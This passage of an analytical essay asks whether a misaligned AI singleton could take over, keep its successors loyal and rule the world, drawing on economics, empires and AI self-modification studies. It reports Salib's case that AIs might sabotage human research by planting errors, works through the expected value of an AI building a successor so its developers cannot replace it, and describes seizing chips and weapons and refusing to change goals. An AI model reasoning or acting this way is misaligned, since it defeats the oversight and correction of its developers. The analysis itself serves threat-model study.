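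Inspectors can also miss gradual drift if they compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose they raise the alarm if a new version differs from the previous one by more than 1 unit on some scale, and each version moves 0.9 units in the same direction. They never raise the alarm, and after a hundred versions the ruler is 90 units from where it started. If they compared each version with the original, they would raise the alarm at the second. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for keeping AI systems aligned while they improve themselves, measures drift from the original model for this reason.

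A singleton could store a copy of its original self and keep consulting it. But the copy would be judging minds far more capable than itself, much as people would have to judge a superintelligence.

Some evidence comes from *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), which reports 54 experiments in which six current models could change themselves. Some runs told the model to aim for improvement, some for happiness, and some left it free. A shared core of values survived the changes, and no model developed values that favoured deception, manipulation or harm. Whether a model eventually stopped changing itself depended mostly on which model it was, and much less on its aim. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Models were most likely to stop in the runs that gave them the most freedom.

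This is mildly reassuring about short sequences of changes, but the models were revising themselves in a limited setting and were not becoming far more capable. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the formal results on keeping goals apply to idealised agents, and that alignment has shifted in experiments over a limited number of updates. It is not yet known whether safeguards last over longer sequences.

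Hao and Ho also gave their models control over a successor. Models that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as a goal or a set of weights, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. So some models already lean towards preserving what they identify with, but they are far from being able to do it reliably.

### Might it refuse to improve?

A singleton that couldn't solve these problems might decide not to build successors. Salib argues that this would be the sensible choice for most AIs able to improve themselves, since if people have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, a less capable AI does too.

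Salib relies on a known weakness of training, that an AI may learn to value something that merely went along with the reward. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every one. When researchers put it in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept gathering keys it could not use.

Suppose a paperclip AI has come to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. It trains a better version on the same rewards, and the better version discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward, but to the first AI, which cares about bending, it is a powerful rival that will use up the metal. The first AI could avoid this only by finding its own real goals and transferring them to its successor, and nobody knows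 how to do that yet.

An AI might try to improve gradually and stop when it noticed its values changing. Salib replies that by then the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not go back.

An AI's choice therefore depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the danger, and solving alignment. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and solving alignment is hardest, since nobody has done it. If the abilities appear in that order, AIs of roughly human ability would understand the risk and refuse to improve themselves further, so progress would level off for a time, at least if the AIs had any say. Salib adds that they might also work together to slow human research, for instance by planting errors in code and data.

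The obvious weakness is that companies will keep building better models whatever the current ones prefer, and Salib accepts that people could push AI past the human level themselves. The prospect of being replaced also changes what an AI should prefer. Suppose a faithful successor is worth 1 to an AI, an unfaithful one 0, and carrying on unimproved 0.6. An AI that can safely carry on should build a successor only if the chance of a faithful one is above 60%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a model that has a 5% chance of sharing its goals. Staying as it is would then be worth only 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105. If building its own successor would prevent the replacement, an 11% chance of a faithful one is enough.

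Competition pushes an AI towards reckless self-improvement, but a singleton has no competitors. It could put off improving itself until it had solved alignment, because it would already have stopped every rival project. Salib's argument is therefore much more convincing for an established singleton than for AIs still struggling to become one. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, falls between these two cases. It can't safely make itself smarter, so it seeks power with the intelligence it already has.

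Some improvements would be safer than others. A singleton could run the same mind on faster chips, or run more copies of it, without any new training. Salib thinks even this might produce new goals, because a mind running thousands of times faster would face different choices from a slow one. That seems possible, but the risk is surely smaller than the risk of training a new mind.

### One mind or a firm of minds?

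So far we have assumed that a ruler would be one mind with helpers, but those minds might merge completely, or it might be impossible to merge them.

Companies, armies and research institutes achieve things that no individual could. If the same is true of AIs, the most powerful agents will be teams, because even a very capable AI could gain something by devoting a small part of its computing power to colleagues. Those teams would have the usual problems of large firms, including members who leave. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also argue from earlier major transitions in evolution that the idea of a single giant mind gathering all intelligence into itself is almost certainly wrong.

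A good reply comes from the same kind of biology. In one of those transitions, single cells became parts of animals and lost their independence. Human minds have stayed separate largely because each is enclosed in a skull and can pass information to others only slowly, through speech and writing. AIs might share memories and skills directly, loading an ability when they needed it and dropping it afterwards, until it was hard to say where one mind ended and the next began.

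Nature stays diverse because a species' success creates pressure against it. A predator that becomes too good at hunting runs short of prey, and the surviving prey are those with better defences. No species replaces all the others, and stronger selection only reinforces this balance. But this holds only while no single trait wins against every opponent. General intelligence may be a trait that does, since it lets humans, who cannot outswim a dolphin, build submarines. If greater intelligence always won, one mind could fill every role with specialists it made, and the world would then contain a great variety of minds under one controller.

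The disagreement is about whether independent minds can do anything that one mind can't reproduce inside itself. Exploration is perhaps the best candidate, since a hundred research groups that disagree will try more ideas than one group that has agreed on the best approach. A singleton could imitate this by letting some of its parts think for themselves for a few years and then absorbing what they found. But a part with enough freedom to surprise the singleton could also turn against it, and the singleton would see the part's independence as misalignment.

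Human firms are an uncertain guide here because their members can leave. In 1957, eight employees of William Shockley's semiconductor company resigned and founded a competitor, Fairchild Semiconductor, which soon overtook it. They could do this because they kept their knowledge and could find an investor. A subagent whose ruler controlled every chip and every source of energy would have nowhere to go. The comparison with firms fits best where subagents hold their own resources, which a careful ruler would try to prevent.

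Even if AI teams turn out like firms, a singleton would still be possible, because it need not be monolithic. But its ruler would have to keep spending effort on managing the teams.

Distance might let a subagent stay independent when nothing else would. A singleton can shut down a disloyal subagent on Earth within a second, and one near Neptune within hours. If the subagent is a hundred light years away, the singleton learns of a rebellion a century after it began, and its response takes at least another century to arrive. It could send inspectors along with the subagent, but it would have to trust them too. At that distance, its control would depend almost entirely on having built the subagent correctly.

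## Can one agent govern the whole world, and for how long?

Even if all its copies and subagents stayed loyal, a singleton would still have to govern the world. Economists have long argued that no single authority could do this well, and no one has ever done it. Both arguments are based mostly on how people govern people, so it is unclear which of their premises would also apply to a machine.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

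The best-known economic objection comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A mind that knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences could find the best use of everything by pure logic, but no mind ever has all these facts, because each person knows only a few of them. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Official statistics leave such details out, because they lump together items that differ in location and quality.

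Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, so its users economise and some switch to substitutes. The makers of the substitutes then adjust too. Hardly any of them need to know that a mine has closed. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who also needs prices to fit his choices into the wider economy.

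Part of Hayek's argument against central planning depends on human limits. People can't write down everything they know, and they sometimes have reasons to hide it. A factory manager who expects a higher target next year may understate what the factory can make. A singleton's subagents could send complete records, and if they shared its goal they would have no reason to lie. Hayek also stressed that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them. This is a serious problem for a ruler that wants to satisfy everybody, but not for one that wants only paperclips. A misaligned singleton might therefore find planning easier than a benevolent one would.

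Other parts would apply to any agent. Circumstances change while reports are in transit, and planning a large economy takes a lot of computation. If the computation grew with the cube of the number of different products, planning for a thousand times as many products would take a billion times as much. Hayek pointed out that even a single mind with all the data would not recalculate everything after each small change. It would give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance and consult only those numbers. A superintelligent planner would probably do something similar, so its economy might run on prices without independent owners.

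An AI ruler would also have trouble supervising its own subagents, which would be vast in number and in some cases nearly as complex as the ruler. If the ruler used 1% of the world's computing power and its subagents used the rest, it could rethink only about 1% of their decisions as thoroughly as they had. Adding computers would not help if the subagents' computing power grew in proportion. This is probably the part of Hayek's argument that applies best when machines replace people. It limits how closely a ruler can direct its world, but a ruler can still set goals and inspect samples of its subagents' work.

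The Soviet Union is the usual evidence for Hayek's view. Private household plots covered about 3% of its farmland and produced roughly a quarter of its farm output by value. But households grew the more valuable crops, often fed their animals with fodder from the collective farms, and worked harder when they could keep what they produced. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of scattered knowledge from those of weak incentives, and loyal subagents would not have the incentive problem.

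### Why firms stop growing

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because a manager orders it. Coase answered that using the market is costly. People have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long-term contract must also leave details open, because the buyer doesn't yet know what will be needed. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

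Planning inside a firm saves a lot, yet one giant firm doesn't produce everything. According to a later essay that shares Coase's title, *The Nature of the Firm*, his main explanation was that resources become harder to direct as their number grows. A firm expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market.

Suppose every market transaction costs 10 units, and the cost of organising each extra transaction inside a firm rises steadily, reaching 1 unit for the hundredth and 10 for the thousandth. The firm will stop growing at a thousand transactions. If AI made internal organisation ten times cheaper, the firm would grow to ten thousand, but if AI also made market transactions ten times cheaper, it would stay at a thousand. Coase thought that the telephone and telegraph tended to make firms larger by making distant operations easier to organise.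 AI might do the same, but it could also make markets cheaper to use, because AI agents could find suppliers and agree contracts in seconds. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Loyal AI copies would avoid some of the problems that limit firms, such as employees who pursue their own interests. But a larger organisation has more parts that may need to work together. Ten departments form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million. Layers of management reduce the number of connections, but each layer passes on only a summary of what it knows, which loses detail much as Hayek's statistics do. An AI could send far longer summaries than a human manager, though it would still have to leave things out.

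A singleton would also lack the outside market that every firm has. Coase notes that people can always go back to the open market if an employer directs resources badly. A ruler that owned everything could not use outside prices to tell whether it was wasting resources. It could run two regions by different methods and compare the results, but it would then have to tolerate methods it thought were worse.

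Coase's limit works because rivals take business from a firm that has grown too large. A singleton that had grown too large would waste resources, but no rival could replace it. His argument is therefore more relevant to how an AI could become a singleton than to whether it could remain one. An AI that tried to absorb the world economy one company at a time might stop growing well before it controlled the whole economy. One that seized the chip factories and weapons would not need to organise everything else efficiently.

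### How much variety can one state hold?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore applied a similar trade-off to countries in a 1997 article and in their book *The Size of Nations* (2003). A large state spreads the cost of government and defence over more taxpayers, but it has to govern people who want different things.

In a simple version of their model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what they want from government. Each state covers a stretch of length s, with its capital in the middle. Running a government costs F whatever its size, so each citizen pays F/s. Each citizen also loses h for every unit of distance from the capital, and the average distance is s/4. The average cost per person is

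F/s + hs/4

which is lowest when s = 2√(F/h). If F is 0.02 and h is 0.32, the best size is half the world. Two states cost each person 0.08 on average, compared with 0.10 for a single world state. But if governments could adapt their policies to local wishes so well that h fell to 0.032, a single state would cost 0.028 per person and two states 0.044.

The variety in this model is among the people being governed, so a more intelligent ruler would not remove it. An AI could make this variety matter less by giving every town, or even every person, different rules. If the AI did not care what people wanted, variety would matter to it only through the resistance it caused. If most of its subjects were subagents that shared its goal, h would be close to zero.

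Alesina and Spolaore also concluded that peace and free trade make small countries more viable, because they need neither a large army nor a large home market. This is a problem for a benevolent singleton, because guaranteeing peace and open markets would remove two of the main reasons its regions might want to belong to a larger state. It could let them govern themselves in most matters, as long as none acquired the means to challenge it.

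### The record of empires

No empire has come close to ruling the world. The political scientist Rein Taagepera estimated the areas of large states over several thousand years. The table gives some of his figures as rounded shares of the Earth's land.

| Empire | Approximate date of greatest extent | Area, millions of square kilometres | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% |
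| Rome | AD 117 | 5 | 3% |
| Mongol | 1300 | 24 | 16% |
| Qing China | 1790 | 15 | 10% |
| Russia | 1895 | 23 | 15% |
| Britain | 1920 | 35.5 | 24% |

An empire's share of the world's population can differ from its share of the land. Qing China had more than a third of the world's people around 1820 but only a tenth of the land. A century later, Britain ruled roughly a quarter of both.

Most of these rulers could not have governed the world even if they had conquered it. Nobody knew of all the inhabited continents until a few hundred years ago, and orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship until the nineteenth century. There have therefore been few serious tests of whether one ruler could govern the world. The Mongol empire began to break up about thirty years after Genghis Khan died, when two of his grandsons fought over the succession.

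Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) explains why leading states decline. A state grows rich and acquires distant interests, which it needs armies and fleets to protect. Economic growth then shifts to other countries, while the state's commitments stay the same. It spends more of its income on defence and invests less, so it falls further behind. Kennedy, a historian, called this "imperial overstretch". Habsburg Spain, for example, fought in the Netherlands and the Mediterranean at the same time and defaulted on its debts repeatedly in the sixteenth century.

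Overstretch is mainly a problem of relative decline. Spain suffered because France, England and the Dutch could take advantage of its weakness, but a singleton would have no such rivals. It could, however, spend more on controlling a region than the region was worth. Human garrisons are expensive because soldiers need food, pay and leave. Robots that built and repaired themselves from local materials would reduce the expense, although somebody or something would have to make sure they remained loyal.

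### Does history lead to one government?

The historical evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom bases his singleton hypothesis on the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to regional alliances and international institutions. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, which argues that societies grow more complex because people keep finding ways to gain by cooperating.

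The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages, and only about 160 by the 1970s. He compared this decline to competitive exclusion in biology, in which two species that depend on the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. He extended his curve and predicted a single world state by about 2300.

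The projected date of a single world government depends heavily on how the trend is extended. If the number of political units kept falling by the same percentage each year as it did on average from 1000 BC to the 1970s, it would reach one around the year 3800. Carneiro's date is much earlier because his curve gets steeper. Extending the growth in the area of the largest empire, from Persia's to Britain's, also gives a date near 3800. But ending the line with Russia, the largest country today, instead of the British Empire moves the date to around 6800.

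The number of independent states has grown since 1945, so it doesn't fit a simple downward curve. The United Nations had 51 members then and has 193 now, mostly because the European empires, and later the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, broke up. These figures exaggerate the increase, because some independent countries weren't members in 1945. Someone who had only the past eighty years to go on would still predict more states.

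Extrapolation is also a poor guide to the last step. A conqueror can absorb one of hundreds of small states without alarming the rest, but when only three large powers remain, each has an obvious reason to help the weaker of the other two. The consolidation that reduced 600,000 political units to 160 may therefore stop before it reaches one, and nuclear weapons make the final conquests far more dangerous than the early ones.

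The political theorist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the process would continue because individuals and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and fight when denied this. As weapons become more destructive, these fights become harder to bear. He expected states to first accept one another's right to exist, then stop using war to settle disputes, then defend one another against aggressors, and finally give up their separate armed forces to a common authority. Wendt guessed that this might take one or two centuries.

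Wendt thought that a world empire created by conquest would be unstable, because its subjects would keep demanding recognition. If he is right, history tends toward a world state that people accept, not a misaligned AI that seizes power. But an AI's subagents might have no desire for recognition, and then his mechanism would not operate among them. His argument also depends on states surviving long enough to learn from their wars, and it is hard to see how a world state could be inevitable if it depends on human choices.

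The trend is some evidence that large-scale government is possible and that better communication tends to extend it, but it isn't evidence that one AI will soon rule the world.

### Ruling without managing

Bostrom answers the economic objections by arguing that a singleton need not micromanage. He suggests that a superintelligent one might even use evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select designs as natural selection does, to increase diversity within its domain. On this model, a singleton could leave most production to markets and most public services to local governments. It would decide only matters that affected its supremacy and whatever else it cared about most.

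A minimal ruler needs to know less than Hayek's planner. It can ignore details such as which steamers are half-empty if it knows where the advanced weapons and the large computers are. It can also collect taxes without planning production, as ordinary governments do.

British rule in India is a rough precedent. Around 1900, an elite civil service of about a thousand officials headed a government of some 300 million people. Indian clerks, police and soldiers did most of the work, and Indian princes governed about two-fifths of the territory under British supervision. This let the British rule cheaply, but it also made them dependent on these people. Once enough of them stopped cooperating, British rule became very hard to maintain. India became independent in 1947.

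A singleton that delegated this much would face the same trade-off. The more freedom it gave local governments and companies, the better they could use what they knew, but the more easily they could organise resistance. A singleton with complete control of the weapons could allow a lot of freedom, while one with shaky control might have to interfere more and accept a poorer economy.

A singleton can also survive being inefficient. If central control halved a country's output, the country would fall behind its neighbours, but a world ruler that halved the world's output would just have half as much as it could have had. The economic arguments give good reasons to expect waste, which would matter to an AI that wanted as much output as possible, but they give little reason to expect the ruler to lose power.

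### What ends tyrannies?

In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a government with total control could last. He notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not survive for long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives.

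Caplan asks whether these regimes ended because of something inherent in totalitarianism or because of bad luck. His answer focuses on succession. A totalitarian regime needs new leaders as committed and ruthless as its founders, but leaders who can see that other countries are richer and freer tend to lose faith in the system. A regime could shield its future leaders from outside influences, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. In a later Econlib discussion, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarizes Caplan as attributing the collapse of Soviet communism to a loss of nerve among Stalin's successors, culminating in Gorbachev.

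A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork (Econlib 2008). In "The Totalitarian Threat", he puts the chance at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. These figures imply that he thinks the chance of a single world country is at most about one in five.

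North Korea complicates Caplan's account. It has existed since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union did. Power has passed from father to son twice without any obvious softening, and its neighbours South Korea and China are much richer. So a regime can sometimes manage succession and fall far behind without collapsing, although North Korea also has nuclear weapons and Chinese support. Resistance can also bring down a regime before succession becomes a problem. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists resistance, war and failed succession as typical causes of collapse.

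### Could AI remove those causes?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, would remove most of these causes. Lock-in is a state in which the ruling goals or institutions can no longer be changed. They think AGI would make it technically possible to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

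The argument covers each way human regimes fail. Leaders die, but a digital mind can run indefinitely or restart from a saved copy. Later generations reinterpret the founders' wishes, but an institution could store a digital version of the founders' minds and consult it in disputes. Soldiers and officials may refuse orders or rebel, but AI systems that shared the institution's goal would have no reason to do either. And nobody could conquer an institution strong enough to defeat any outside threat.

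Keeping the record intact is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a century. If an institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance of losing the correct version is about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. The institution could repair the damaged copies and begin the next century with nine good ones. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them in different places and on different kinds of equipment.

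Making the institution act on the record is much harder. Finnveden and colleagues assume that its builders could make AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal. A misaligned AI that took over would already have a goal, but it would have to pass that goal on to its successors as it improved itself, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Even a small risk of collapse matters over such long periods. The table shows how many years a regime has a 50% chance of surviving if its annual risk of collapse stays constant.

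| Chance of collapse each year | Even chance of lasting |
|---|---|
| 0.45% | About 150 years |
| 0.1% | About 700 years |
| 0.001% | About 70,000 years |
| 0.00007% | About 1 million years |

The first row roughly matches the record of ancient empires. Samuel Arbesman, using Taagepera's data on 41 of them, found that they lasted 220 years on average and that their risk of collapse did not change with age. At that rate, about 1% would last a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of collapse more than six thousand times lower.

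No one could demonstrate such a low risk by observation. However, the risk need not stay the same. Suppose a singleton has a 10% chance of collapse in its first century, and it learns enough in each century to halve the risk in the next. Its chance of never collapsing is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, its chance of lasting even a thousand years would be only 35%. The case for extremely long rule therefore depends on whether a ruler can keep removing threats faster than new ones appear.

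Holden Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he names his claim that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years as one of the weakest points in his series on AI. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and mentions that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised him for it.

### What could still bring it down

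Robin Hanson has suggested that a world government might rot. Old software becomes harder to change as programmers add patches, and old companies and legal codes tend to become rigid. This usually matters little, because newer systems replace the old ones. A singleton would have nothing outside itself to replace it. It could redesign its institutions from scratch every few centuries, but each redesign would risk a serious mistake.

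Uniformity is another weakness. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because they all ran the same program. If a singleton's police, inspectors and factories all ran copies of one mind, a flaw in that mind would affect them all at once. The singleton could use several different designs, but it would then have to trust minds that reasoned differently from its own.

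Even a cautious singleton could never be certain which experiments were dangerous. If it met no serious challenge for ten thousand years, it would also have good reason to put fewer resources into detecting one, and its defences might no longer suit the challenge that eventually came.

Some threats to a world ruler would come from beyond Earth. In roughly a billion years the Sun will be bright enough to make Earth uninhabitable, so a ruler that wanted to last longer would have to move elsewhere or control how much sunlight the planet received. It might also meet an alien civilisation. Expanding into space would protect it from local disasters, but colonies many light years away would be very hard to control.

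A singleton might also choose to change its goals while staying in power. A world republic could repeatedly amend its constitution, as the United States has done 27 times, and remain the only authority at the top. Lock-in requires a ruler that refuses to reconsider its goals, or people who cannot make it do so. An AI with a fixed goal would have a strong instrumental reason to refuse.
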